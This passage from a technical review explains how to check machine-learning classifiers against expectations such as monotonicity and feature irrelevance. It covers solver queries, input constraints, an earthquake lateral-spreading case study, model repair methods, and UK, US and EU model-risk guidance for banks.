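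A follow-up, *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021), extended the approach to requirements that users specify themselves. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025) surveys learning-based testing more broadly. For systems with internal states, such as network protocols, *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking* examines the same cycle of learning a model, checking it and trying the results on the real system. It uses 77 benchmark models of real protocol implementations and embedded controllers.

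### A language model as auditor

Liu and Yang had a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, choose the queries. They trained eight classifiers on data from a stroke trial to predict death or dependency, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. In eight copies, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age or drowsiness, so that it lowered the predicted risk. The language model could send code that queried a classifier for its scores, but could not see inside the classifier. It audited each copy three times and found the reversal in 21 of the 24 runs on these eight copies. The three misses were all on the copy with the smallest reversal.

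A short script found all eight reversals by computing the average effect of each factor on a list of established risk factors and reporting every negative one. The people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for, and the reversals were easy to detect because they affected every patient with the factor. A violation confined to a small group of patients would hardly change the average.

For the same reason, the study's check of the auditor's reports was stricter than the definition of monotonicity requires. The auditor made 113 checkable claims that a factor works in the wrong direction, and 91 of them failed the check because the factor's average effect was not negative. But in 29 of those 91, the factor did work in the wrong direction for at least 5 percent of the training patients. These 29 claims are correct if the user expects the factor never to lower the predicted risk. The other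 62 either hold for fewer than 5 percent of the patients or are false.

### Curves for single predictions

Another common check is to vary one feature of a real case, hold the others fixed, and plot the model's output as an *individual conditional expectation* curve. If the feature is monotone for the score, no such curve falls.

Yakushev and colleagues summarise these curves in a *normalized monotonicity index*. If *A* is the number of cases with at least one violation and *B* the number without any, the index is

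(*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*).

The index runs from −1, when every case has a violation, to 1, when none has. An index of 0 means that half of the cases have a violation. The language model GPT-5 was asked to build decision trees that respect given directions. Its trees scored 1.00 on three datasets and 0.99 on a fourth, where about one case in 200 had a violation.

A perfect score covers only the cases in the sample, so it doesn't prove that the model has no violations. If none of 100 randomly chosen applicants has a violation, up to 3 percent of all applicants could still have one, at 95 percent confidence. The computer also evaluates each curve at a limited number of points. In the earlier university example, steps of 0.1 would miss the glitch at a grade of 8.65. For a decision tree, comparing the branches quickly shows whether any violation exists, so curves are unnecessary.

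Yakushev and colleagues write that LightGBM's constraints guarantee a perfect index. Sharma and Wehrheim published two counterexamples in 2020, so the guarantee is worth checking for the version in use, although later releases may have fixed the fault.

Averaging the curves, as many tools do, loses even more information. In the fruit classifier, sweetness counts toward apple for some round fruits and against it for others. The output for apple, averaged over all combinations of colour and shape, is 1/4 both with and without sweetness, so the average curve is flat and sweetness appears irrelevant when it is not.

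### Learning the whole model

An auditor with enough queries could try to reconstruct the classifier exactly and then verify the copy. Algorithms for this use two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the algorithm submits one instance and receives its label, which is what an interface provides. In an *equivalence query*, it submits a proposed copy and receives either confirmation that the copy agrees with the classifier on every instance or an instance on which they differ.

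For ordered decision diagrams, the learner starts with a small diagram and uses an equivalence query to check whether it matches the classifier. When the query returns an instance on which the two differ, the learner uses membership queries to find where the diagram is wrong, and adds the missing node. *Query Learning Algorithm for Ordered Multi-Terminal Binary Decision Diagrams* gives an algorithm that needs at most *n* equivalence queries for a diagram with *n* nodes. It also needs about 6*n*² membership queries when the diagram is large and has few labels, which is six million for 1,000 nodes. As with compilation, the diagram for a forest or a network may be far too large to learn this way.

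The greater obstacle is that no interface answers equivalence queries. Someone who has the weights can answer them with a solver, and the method then becomes another way to compile a network. An auditor who can only query the classifier has to compare the copy with it on random instances. If the two agree on all *M*, she can be 95 percent confident that they differ on less than about 3/*M* of all instances.

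Suppose she then proves that the copy is monotone in income. Any pair that violates monotonicity in the real classifier must contain an instance on which the copy and the classifier differ. There are half as many pairs as instances, so the violation rate is at most twice the share of instances on which they differ, or 6/*M*. If she had spent the same *M* queries on *M*/2 random pairs, the 3/*N* bound would also have given 6/*M*. For a single expectation, learning a copy therefore gives no stronger guarantee than testing random pairs, and building the copy takes extra queries. However, the same *M* comparisons also cover the other nineteen features and any expectation she thinks of later.

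A copy that has not passed such a comparison is weaker evidence, even if it fits well. In Liu and Yang's study, the language model also wrote formulas that imitated the audited models and accounted for 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' scores. The formulas' results still differed from the real scores by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, which is enough to hide a small effect in the wrong direction.

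## Excluding inputs that cannot occur

The verification queries cover all combinations of feature values, so a model can fail a check because of an input that cannot occur. An auditor may, for instance, get a counterexample in which the applicant has a university degree but never went to school, or is both employed and unemployed. To avoid this, we can restrict a query to *admissible* instances, meaning those that satisfy a given set of constraints.

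Suppose a user of the fruit classifier believes that no fruit is both sweet and green. This constraint excludes (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) and leaves six instances. It changes several of the earlier results:

- An apple now stays an apple when it turns green. The only counterexample was the sweet apple (1,0,1), and the constraint excludes its green counterpart.
- The frequency of sweetness among bananas falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because (1,1,0) was one of the two sweet bananas.
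- Every instance gets a label, because (1,1,1) was the only one without any.

However, sweet green apples do exist. The constraint is false, and it hides a real fault in the classifier.

The second result also breaks a rule from the section on frequency. Sweetness is still irrelevant to bananas, but its frequency is no longer 1/2. The rule relied on every member of the class having a counterpart, and the counterpart of the banana (0,1,0) has been excluded.

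### Adding constraints to the queries

Let φ be a Boolean function that is 1 for admissible instances and 0 for all others. The definitions then become:

- A feature is irrelevant to a class if no two admissible instances differ only in that feature while exactly one of them belongs to the class.
- A feature is monotone for a class if no admissible member that lacks it has an admissible counterpart outside the class that differs only in having it.
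- A feature is mandatory if every admissible member of the class has it, and forbidden if none does.
- The frequency of *x* is #(*f* = 1, φ = 1 and *x* = 1) / #(*f* = 1 and φ = 1).

We add φ to the solver's formula once for each copy of the model. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) adds constraints to explanation queries in the same way. Counting with a compiled circuit takes more work, because we must compile the classifier and the constraints together, and the resulting circuit may be larger than one for the classifier alone.

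Constraints only remove potential counterexamples, so they can turn a failed check of relevance, monotonicity or mandatory features into a pass, but never a pass into a failure. Running the check without optional constraints first is therefore sensible, because if the model passes, nobody needs to agree on which applicants are possible.

This also gives a bank that wants its model to pass a reason to add constraints, so an auditor should find out which constraints the pass depends on. Yu and colleagues give a simple procedure for explanations, which also works here. The auditor removes one constraint at a time, repeats the check, and puts the constraint back only if the check fails. The constraints that remain are all needed for the pass, and a person can judge whether they are true.

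### Passes that test nothing

In the earlier example, three Boolean features encode employment status. Changing only "employed" always leaves an applicant with two statuses or none, so no two admissible inputs differ only in that feature. The feature therefore passes the checks for irrelevance and monotonicity, even if the classifier approves loans only for employed people. Such a pass is *vacuous*, because there were no pairs to compare. For categories, the remedy given earlier was to compare all the permitted settings of the group of features.

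The apple check shows a less obvious version of this. The expectation is about apples that are not green. Two admissible pairs that differ only in greenness remain, so the feature appears to be tested, but neither pair contains such an apple.

One more solver call can detect a vacuous pass. For irrelevance, we ask the solver for any two admissible instances that differ only in the feature. For monotonicity, we also require that the instance without the feature belong to the class. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the pass is worthless because there were no cases to check.

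A check can also be vacuous for part of the population. Yu and colleagues use the Adult census data, in which one column records a person's relationship to the household. In a small extract, every married man is a "husband" and every married woman a "wife". If we adopt these rules as constraints, changing only the sex of a married person always produces an instance that the constraints exclude. A proof that sex is irrelevant then covers only unmarried people, but the solver's answer would not show this.

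### Changing linked features together

The obvious remedy is to change "husband" to "wife" along with the person's sex. Yu and colleagues give an abstract example of features that can only change together. A classifier outputs whether the number of present features among *a*, *b* and *c* is odd or even, and *a* always equals *b*. Changing *a* and *b* together never affects the output, so they are jointly irrelevant, and this check covers inputs that can occur. If the classifier instead outputs "yes" when *a* and *c* are both present, changing *a* and *b* together alters the output whenever *c* is present. A test of *a* alone would have passed vacuously, because *a* cannot change without *b*.

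A constraint forbids certain combinations of feature values but doesn't specify how to repair them. In another of their examples, a model predicts a low income for a separated man whom the data record as "not in family". Changing his marital status to "married" would raise the prediction, but it breaks a rule that men who are not in a family are separated. Changing his relationship as well would satisfy the rule, which allows any relationship other than "not in family". If the solver chooses the relationship, it may pick one that alters the prediction by itself, and we would wrongly attribute the change to his marital status.

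Sometimes a definition determines the repair. For example, the ratio of debt to income must fall when income rises and debt stays the same. Other cases require causal knowledge. Suppose a bank expects that more education never turns an approval into a refusal. It may mean that the applicant's income stays the same, or that her income rises to what the extra education would have brought. Testing the second version requires an estimate of how much education raises income. Comparing the incomes of educated and uneducated people doesn't provide that estimate, because they differ in other ways too.

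For protected features, this choice can determine whether we find the feature relevant. In the earlier example with part-time work, sex is irrelevant if we hold working hours fixed. If we change a woman's hours along with her sex, on the grounds that she would probably have worked full-time as a man, the classifier's answer changes. Analyzing the classifier cannot tell us whether that assumption is right, because it is an assumption about society. An auditor who changes features together should therefore state which ones she links and why.

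### Where constraints come from

The safest constraints come from the encoding, because the rows they exclude don't describe any input to the original model. For example, encoding a category with ten values as ten Boolean features creates 1,024 combinations, of which only ten can occur.

Experts can add rules from their own knowledge, for example that a degree requires schooling or that a standard error cannot be negative. The second rule would have excluded the glitch that Chandra and colleagues found in the breast cancer model. Experts can also limit the range of each feature. Kumar checks the earthquake models only within such limits, so a proof does not cover an earthquake outside them.

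Writing rules by hand is slow, so Yu and colleagues extract them from data. They build on a paper by Gorji and Rubin from the same year, which argued for using constraints in explanations. Their program deletes the label column and treats each value of each remaining feature as a label to predict. A solver then lists short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the training data. The program blocks logically equivalent duplicates, such as "married men are husbands" and "married people who are not husbands are women".

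In tests on 62 versions of 24 public datasets, the program found about 2,100 rules per dataset on average and took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the versions. On data the program had not seen, the rules were about 99 percent accurate on average.

The rules nearly doubled the average size of explanations for boosted trees trained on the Adult data. The smallest set of features that had to change to alter a prediction contained 1.1 features on average without the rules and 2.1 with them. Many of the single-feature changes that altered a prediction must therefore have broken a rule. Some of the resulting inputs were surely impossible, but others may have described unusual people.

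When a check imposes thousands of rules at once, 99 percent accuracy for each rule may not be enough. If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1 percent of people, people break 20 of them on average. The constraints exclude only 1 percent of the population if the same people break all the rules, but they could exclude almost everybody if different people break different rules.

A rule can be false even if the data contain no exceptions to it. If it holds for 5,000 randomly chosen customers, up to about 0.06 percent of all customers could break it, at 95 percent confidence. The guarantee is weaker if a program picked the rule from thousands of candidates because it fitted the data. For example, a bank's records might contain no widows under 25, and a program could infer that none exist. The check would then ignore young widows, although the model was trained without any and is therefore more likely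 to classify them strangely. Yu and colleagues suggest dropping rules that fail too often on further data, but a rule that fails for one person in 2,000 would pass most such tests.

### Searching for counterexamples near the data

Varshney and colleagues use the data, not only rules, to guide the solver. Their tool for testing the sensitivity of tree ensembles has two ways of keeping its pairs of inputs realistic.

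The first is to prefer common values. The tool computes the share of the data in each interval between a feature's thresholds. It then finds the pair of inputs with the largest product of these shares across all features of both inputs. Mixed-integer solvers can only maximise sums, so the tool maximises the sum of the shares' logarithms, which gives the same best pair.

The second method is to forbid empty regions. The solver Z3 searches for boxes that contain no data points. Each box is defined by a few limits, such as "age above 80 and more than 90 hours of work a week". The tool adds up to 1,500 constraints that keep both inputs out of these boxes.

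An addition to the two-copy encoding also made the tool faster. If no test on the path to a leaf involves a chosen feature, either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. Stating this explicitly lets the solver ignore most of the leaves when it compares the scores. In 1,290 searches that each varied a single feature, the tool never reached its one-hour limit, while the earlier tool by Ahmad and colleagues reached it 205 times. The paper's models with the most trees had 800 trees and an average depth of four or five, while its deepest models had a depth of eight and 60 trees.

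To measure realism, Varshney and colleagues computed the distance from the nearest data point to the region around each counterexample in which the model's output stays the same, leaving out the features under test:

| Search | Mean distance from the data |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.57 |
| Forbidding empty boxes | 0.31 |
| Preferring common values | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.17 |

The combined search came closer to the data than the unrestricted search in about 86 percent of cases, but was further away in about 12 percent.

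For example, when age was the feature under test on the Adult data, the unrestricted search returned two people, aged 66 and 86, who were recorded as never having worked, yet also as having a transport occupation and working 92 hours a week. The combined search returned two self-employed managers with doctorates, aged 33 and 46, who worked 40 hours a week. This pair is much more plausible, except that both people are women recorded as husbands.

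"Female" and "husband" are both common values, and multiplying their separate shares ignores how rarely they occur together. When sex was the feature under test, the tool changed a husband from male to female and left "husband" in place, which is another instance of the problem of linked features. The rule that married women are wives would exclude both pairs. But Yu and colleagues' program accepts only rules without exceptions, so a single record of a female husband, even a clerical error, would stop it from learning this rule.

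### Whether unrealistic counterexamples matter

Varshney and colleagues consider counterexamples far from the data weak evidence of a fault. Their example is a model that classifies handwritten digits. An unrestricted search finds one image that the model labels 3 and another that it labels 8, but both are meaningless blobs. A developer with limited time would learn more from a legible 3 that turns into an 8 after a small change.

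Kumar takes the opposite view. An earlier earthquake model with about 84 percent accuracy predicted less ground movement under stronger shaking, but only where data were sparse. Kumar calls these regions "precisely the regions where reliable predictions matter most". In well-covered regions, a test set will probably expose a serious fault. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* likewise counts sensitive regions throughout the input space, whether or not they contain data. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) lists questions worth asking, including how a model behaves in areas that its training data did not cover.

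One of Kumar's own specifications shows how little accuracy reveals there. It requires that a model never predict spreading at sites more than 2.5 km from the nearest free face, such as a river bank, if the shaking is weaker than 0.35 g. Only four of the 7,291 sites in the data meet these conditions, so a model could be wrong about all four and lose just 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. An ordinary boosted model with 82.5 percent accuracy violated the specification. A narrower version, limited to flat ground, applies to only one site. Without that site, a search that forbids empty boxes could have excluded the region the specification covers.

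Both sides have a point, because "unrealistic" can mean either impossible or merely unseen. The two cannot be told apart from the data, because neither kind of input appears there. For example, a bank has repayment data only for people to whom it has lent money. If it has always refused applicants without a permanent job, the data contain no such people, but they will start to appear as soon as the policy changes.

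A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the bank would send back an application that breaks the constraint. It would send back a form that lists two employment statuses, but not one from a 23-year-old widow. If the bank's software rejects every application that breaks a constraint, the proof covers all applications that reach the classifier, even when someone makes a typing error.

Constraints that the bank would not enforce can still help decide which counterexamples to examine first. Varshney and colleagues' preference for common values affects only this order, so the search still finds a distant counterexample if there is no closer one. Forbidding empty boxes is riskier, because a search that finds no counterexample could have missed one among the applicants inside those boxes.

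## Using the checks before a model is deployed

A solver tests only the expectations that somebody has written down, and it cannot tell whether a counterexample is the model's fault or the expectation's. A bank that wants to run these checks before it deploys a model therefore needs people for the steps before and after the solver's. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the UK bank supervisor's statement on the subject, describes the usual roles. *Users* base decisions on the model's output, *developers* build and test it, an *owner* is accountable for it, and *validators* give an independent opinion on whether it suits its purpose. The procedure could divide among them like this:

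| Step | Who does it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Collect expectations | users and experts in the subject | the list of features and what each one means |
| State them formally | a validator, together with whoever holds the expectation | the encoding of the features and the decision threshold |
| Run the checks | the validator | the trees or weights of the version that will go live |
| Examine the counterexamples | the validator and the expert | the running model and the data near each counterexample |
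| Decide whether the model or the expectation is wrong | the expert and the owner | the purpose of the model |
| Repair the model | the developers | the training data and the training program |
| Check again | the validator | the repaired model and the full list of queries |
| Record the results | the validator and the owner | the bank's register of models |

Users should state their expectations before anyone runs a check, because someone who has seen a counterexample may be tempted to adjust the expectation until the model passes. Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management*, an audit firm's summary of the UK statement, likewise says that banks should test models against success criteria defined beforehand.

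Stating an expectation formally takes more conversation than one might think. For example, "a higher income should never hurt an applicant" could refer to the label or to the score. It also doesn't specify whether the debt-to-income ratio stays fixed or falls as income rises, or what range of incomes counts. A validator can settle most of this by showing the user a pair of invented applicants and asking whether she would object if the model refused the second.

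The validator's independence matters more here than in ordinary testing because adding a constraint on the inputs can turn a failed check into a pass. Under the UK statement, validators should take no part in developing the model and have no stake in its approval. Internal auditors then examine whether the bank followed its own procedure.

Access to the model is the main obstacle when it comes from a vendor. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. The vendor could run the solver, but the bank would then have to trust the vendor whenever it reported a proof.

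The record should contain the formal version of each query, any constraints on the inputs, the exact version of the model, the solver's time limit, the result, and what the bank decided about each counterexample. Without the time limit, a later reader could mistake an unfinished search for a proof. Banks sometimes get even simpler records wrong. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) gives the example of a firm whose policy rates every machine-learning model as at least medium complexity, but whose register lists them as low.

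### A case with 7,291 earthquake sites

Kumar carried out most of these steps on models of *lateral spreading*, in which an earthquake loosens wet soil and the ground slides sideways, usually towards a river bank or another free face. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the ground spread at 42 percent of them. Each site has four features: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face, the slope, and the peak ground acceleration, a measure of how hard the ground shook.

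Kumar wrote down four expectations:

- Deep groundwater: a model should never predict spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 m down.
- Stronger shaking: raising the acceleration should never lower the predicted risk.
- Far and weak: a model should never predict spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face if the acceleration is below 0.35 g.
- Far, weak and flat: the same, but only where the slope is below 0.1 percent.

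The justifications for these expectations differ in strength. Kumar derives the expectation about shaking from soil dynamics. The 5 m limit is a cautious version of an earlier finding that surface effects become negligible when groundwater is 3 to 4 m deep. The limits of 2.5 km and 0.35 g come from the Christchurch earthquake itself, where nobody documented spreading that far from a free face or confirmed it under such weak shaking. The fourth expectation follows from the third, so checking it can only show whether a violation persists on flat ground.

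Kumar checked five models on all four expectations. Two are ensembles of boosted trees, and the other three are *explainable boosting machines*, which learn a curve for each feature and a table for some pairs of features, then add up the values.

| Model | Deep groundwater | Stronger shaking | Far and weak | Far, weak and flat | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | violated | violated | violated | violated | 82.5% |
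| Boosted trees, three features monotone | violated | proved | violated | violated | 69.3% |
| Additive model, unconstrained | violated | violated | violated | violated | 80.1% |
| Additive model, shaking monotone | violated | proved | violated | violated | 70.5% |
| Additive model, all four features monotone | violated | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

### Reading the counterexamples

The table uses the same word for every violation, but the violations by the unconstrained boosted trees differ greatly in importance. The violation of "far and weak" occurs at distances between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face and slopes below 0.05 percent. Testing the model on a regular grid of 1.6 billion points took 184 seconds and missed it, while the solver found it in 0.19 seconds. But this range of distances is only five metres wide and begins exactly at the limit that Kumar chose. If no other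 violation exists, the model would have passed with a limit of 2.51 km.

The violation of "deep groundwater" is more serious because moving the limit would not fix it. Kumar repeated the check with limits from 3 to 6 m, and the model failed at every one. At one site with groundwater at 5.65 m, the model gave a 91 percent probability of spreading. The model therefore gives too little weight to deep groundwater.

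Kumar also computed SHAP scores for this site. Distance contributed +1.67 to the model's score, shaking +0.61, slope +0.52 and groundwater −0.12. Kumar argues that because SHAP ranks groundwater last, an engineer would see a site close to a free face with strong shaking and a steep slope, and accept the prediction. This is a fair warning against reading only the top of the list, but an engineer who expects deep groundwater to rule out spreading should be alarmed that it lowered the score by only 0.12. However, SHAP can't find such a site in the first place.

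### Whether the model or the expectation is wrong

Kumar's procedure changes the model after every counterexample and has no step for rejecting an expectation. For the expectation about shaking, the results suggest that it is also worth answering the bank's question of whether the model or the expectation is wrong.

Making the additive model monotone in shaking alone lowered its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, or about 140 of the 1,459 test sites. This drop is too large to come only from regions with little data, to which Kumar attributes the models' violations. The restriction must also have changed predictions at many ordinary sites, so harder shaking sometimes goes with less spreading in the data themselves.

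One possible reason is that the four features leave out soil. The expectation is about the same site shaking harder, but the data come from different sites, which may match on all four features and still have different soil. All the data come from one earthquake, so acceleration also depends on where a site is. A model may have learned to use acceleration to infer location, and therefore soil. If neighbouring sites ended up in both the training and the test data, this would raise the model's test score.

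Whether the model or the expectation is wrong then depends on the model's purpose. A model used to fill gaps in the map of the 2011 damage can rely on the clue, and would be less accurate without it. But the clue would mislead someone who wants to know what a stronger earthquake would do to a given site, so they should require the model to meet the expectation. Another option is to add the missing feature. Kumar mentions a study that included soil profiles and reached an accuracy above 83 percent, but did not check whether such a model meets the expectation with a smaller loss of accuracy.

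### How far the case generalises

To measure the trade-off more broadly, Kumar trained 33 variants that differed in the number and depth of trees and the number of feature pairs. The unconstrained variants were between 74.0 and 84.2 percent accurate, and the constrained ones between 67.2 and 70.5 percent. Kumar concludes that no variant both satisfies all the expectations and is more than 80 percent accurate.

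That conclusion is correct, but the evidence for it is narrower than it sounds, because only the five models in the table went through all four checks. For the full set of 33, Kumar tested only the expectation about shaking, by varying the acceleration at 120 sampled combinations of the other features. The unconstrained boosted trees failed at all 120 and the unconstrained additive models at 116, so no variant above 80 percent accuracy met this expectation. Kumar found no variant at any accuracy that met all four expectations.

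A classifier that never predicts spreading would be useless, but it would meet all four and be right at 58 percent of the sites. The fully constrained model is right at 67.2 percent, only about nine points more.

The loss of 10 to 15 points is therefore established only for one earthquake, four features and two families of models. In Koklev's study of loan defaults, the loss was usually tiny on the large datasets. The accuracies may not hold for another earthquake either. The Prudential Regulation Authority points out that when the training and test sets come from the same unrepresentative sample, the usual split may not reveal that a model fails elsewhere. Elsewhere, too, a model can pass one check and fail the next, and only running both will show this.

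### Constraints during training

The simplest repair is to retrain with monotone constraints, which takes one training run. The loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing in Koklev's data to 13 points in Kumar's.

Monotonicity constraints fix the direction of a feature's effect but not the level of the output. A model can assign a lower probability of spreading to deeper groundwater and still predict spreading at 5.01 m if the other three features raise the score enough. This is why even the fully constrained additive model failed on deep groundwater. In Kumar's counterexample, the groundwater is at 5.003 m, the free face is 3 m away, the slope is 2.5 percent and the acceleration is 0.46 g, and the model predicts a 50.3 percent probability of spreading.

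Kumar calls this a thin margin, but a solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst. This model's score never falls as the slope or acceleration rises, so at the highest values Kumar allows, a slope of 10.5 percent and an acceleration of 0.57 g, the probability at the same spot must be at least 50.3 percent and could be much higher.

The same reasoning gives a quick check for any model that is monotone in every feature. Among sites with groundwater deeper than 5 m, the riskiest has the shallowest groundwater in that range, zero distance to the free face, the steepest slope and the strongest shaking. If the model does not predict spreading there, it does not predict it at any other site in the group, so a single prediction replaces the solver.

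One can also edit a finished additive model by hand. In earlier work that Kumar describes, engineers saw a dip in the curve for acceleration and replaced it with a rising line, which lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The edit is easy to understand, but the tables for pairs of features can still contain a dip that nobody notices.

### Networks that are monotone by construction

A neural network is monotone if all its weights are at least 0 and the output of each unit never falls as its input rises, because every layer then preserves order. An auditor can confirm the condition on the weights by looking at their signs. Wurm considers this a reasonable alternative to checking an arbitrary network for monotonicity, which is a co-NP-complete problem.

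However, the restriction may exclude the function one needs. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that a network of ReLU units with no negative weights can only compute *convex* functions, in which each further increase in a feature has at least as much effect as the last. Such a network can't learn that an extra 10,000 of income matters less to a rich applicant than to a poor one. Developers therefore used units with bounded outputs, such as sigmoids, but these are harder to train, and a network built from them can't continue a trend beyond a fixed limit.

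Sartor and colleagues prove that reversing the signs removes the limitation. Consider

1 − max(0, 1 − *x*).

This expression equals *x* up to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. No ReLU network with non-negative weights can rise and then level off like this. The first of the expression's two −1 weights reverses the direction of *x*, and the second restores it. ReLU networks with at least four layers and no positive weights can approximate any monotone function. Sartor and colleagues also propose a version that adapts its units to the signs of the weights, so training doesn't have to restrict the weights.

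They report that their method "compares favourably to traditional monotonic architectures". Because this comparison is with other monotone networks, a bank cannot use it to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by replacing an unrestricted network with a monotone one.

Penalizing slopes in the wrong direction, as Liu and colleagues' method does, takes little computation and leaves the network free to learn any function. However, training programs usually apply the penalty at the data points, so the network may still violate the user's expectation elsewhere. Sartor and colleagues warn that certifying such a network with a solver can take too much computation to be practical.

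### Retraining on counterexamples

Developers can also add counterexamples with corrected labels to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the solver finds no more. Wurm mentions this method as another reasonable response, and Kumar lists a version of it as a promising extension. It can handle expectations that no training option covers, such as the one about distant sites with weak shaking.

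Each round requires a training run and a solver call, and the rounds are not guaranteed to end. A single new data point may only move the violation to a nearby input. When the model violates monotonicity, it is also unclear which label to correct. If the bank's model grants a loan at an income of 50,000 and refuses it at 70,000, developers could remove the violation by approving the richer applicant or refusing the poorer one, but these are very different lending policies. The corrected labels come from a rule instead of observed repayments, so developers should mark them as artificial in the data.

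### Overriding the model with a rule

*Rectification*, which Sylvie Coste-Marquis and Pierre Marquis developed, changes the classifier without any retraining. The user states a rule that determines the label of some instances. The rectified classifier follows the rule for these instances and the old model for all others. For a yes/no classifier, the new answer is "yes" if

- the rule requires a "yes", or
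- the old model answers "yes" and the rule does not require a "no".

If the old model and the rule are logical circuits, the repaired model is also a logical circuit, hardly larger than the two together. The repair changes decisions only on instances the rule covers, so the developers know exactly which decisions it affects. But it works only for expectations about single instances. A rule that fixes one label at a time cannot express monotonicity, which concerns pairs of instances.

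A similar repair would have worked in Christchurch. Kumar's models predict spreading when the score is above 0. If we cap the score at 0 wherever the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, and wherever a site is more than 2.5 km from a free face and has an acceleration below 0.35 g, every model meets three of the four expectations by definition. Kumar mentions such a cap as a possible extension but did not test it.

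A model that is already monotone in shaking would stay so with the caps added. Whether the first cap applies does not depend on the shaking, and the second applies only to weak shaking, so a stronger earthquake can remove the second cap but never impose it. The monotone boosted trees with both caps would therefore meet all four expectations. The second cap could not have reduced accuracy on the data, which contain only four sites in its range, none of which spread. The effect of the first depends on how many sites with deep groundwater spread, which Kumar doesn't report. The large loss of accuracy thus comes from the constraints on direction, and the other expectations may reduce accuracy very little.

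Other rules can break a property that the model had. Suppose the bank's model is monotone in income, and the bank adds a rule that applicants with an income below 20,000 and a public guarantee must get a loan. If the old model refuses an applicant with a guarantee and an income of 21,000, she would now get the loan if her income were 19,000, but not at 21,000. The rule may still be good policy, but the expectation about income no longer holds and the bank has to restate it.

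Retraining can change the label of any instance, so the validator has to repeat every check afterwards, including those that the old model passed. After an override, the validator only has to repeat the checks that involve instances covered by the rule.

### What banking rules require

Wurm writes that regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, but cites no rule. The guidance for banks in the United States and the United Kingdom does not support this claim for credit scoring.

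In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued guidance on 17 April 2026 that covers statistical models and machine learning, but not generative AI. It replaces guidance from 2011, and the Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it, and the guidance recommends extra controls if an urgent need leads them to use it before validation. It also recommends drawing on users' knowledge during development. Its passages on testing and validation do not mention monotonicity, irrelevant features or formal proofs.

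The guidance is not binding. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so American banks now have less official guidance on credit scoring.

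The UK statement has applied since 17 May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles concern the register of models, governance, development, independent validation, and what to do when a model performs poorly. None of them requires a model's output to rise or fall with a particular feature. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) amended the statement in April 2026 to clarify that meeting it is not a condition for getting this permission. After first receiving the permission, banks have 12 months to comply.

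The UK statement also calls for *sensitivity analysis*. As Forvis Mazars describe it, the bank tests how far the inputs can move, mainly because of changes in the economy, before the model's performance becomes unacceptable. This can be confused with the sensitivity of a tree ensemble to a feature, but a model could pass the bank's test even if it refuses some applicants because their income is higher.

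One American rule does limit the direction of a feature's effect. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age, but the system may not treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than the younger age group it favours most. A solver can test this with the usual two copies of the model. The expected directions for income, savings and late payments seem to be a matter of professional practice. Banks have good reasons to follow it, because refusing someone for earning more would be hard to defend.

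The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to test these systems against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. Providers choose the metrics, so a bank could include a proof of monotonicity in its tests but does not have to.

UK supervisors gave banks a further reason to consider these checks in October 2025, when they met 21 firms and presented research on SHAP and similar tools, which many banks use to explain their models. In its slides, the Prudential Regulation Authority warned that these tools are likely to mislead about which features matter because they assume that features are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of real data. A proof that a feature is irrelevant or monotone does not need this assumption. The Authority suggested considering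 simpler models, particularly where machine learning improves performance little, and did not recommend formal verification.

### Tools and documented use

PyXAI is a software library from the French research centre CRIL, where Audemard and colleagues work. According to CRIL's *EXPEKCTATION*, the project behind PyXAI aims to build transparent equivalents of opaque models to explain predictions and answer verification queries. CRIL first released the library in November 2022 and published a new version in June 2026.

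CRIL lists two applications of PyXAI outside computer science. Researchers used it to explain forecasts of imbalance prices, which electricity companies pay when they supply more or less than they promised. Others used it in a project to improve care in nursing homes. The title of the electricity study refers to explanations, and CRIL does not say that either project used verification queries. The two projects show that people outside the research group can use the library, but not that anyone checked a model against users' expectations before relying on it.

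Most of the other evidence comes from researchers who trained models themselves to test a method. Koklev, and Chen and Ye, used credit data, and Kumar used the earthquake sites. Kumar presents that study as the first to apply this kind of verification to geotechnical models, and published its code. The closest case to the procedure described here is the breast cancer model, where three oncologists judged the glitch, a counterexample that a solver had found. That work was also part of a research project.

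There is little published evidence that these checks are used routinely, but banks seldom publish their validation reports, so some may run them. Monotone constraints are probably much more common than proofs, since they are a standard option in popular software and don't need a solver. A bank that already uses them could add the per-tree check with almost no extra work to find out whether the constraints worked.

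### What a passed check does not cover

A model can pass every check and still be wrong about many cases, like the earthquake classifier that never predicts spreading. A loan model that learned from the decisions of prejudiced loan officers may also pass. Only a comparison with real outcomes can reveal such errors, and the bank can't make that comparison for applicants it refused because it has no repayment records for them.

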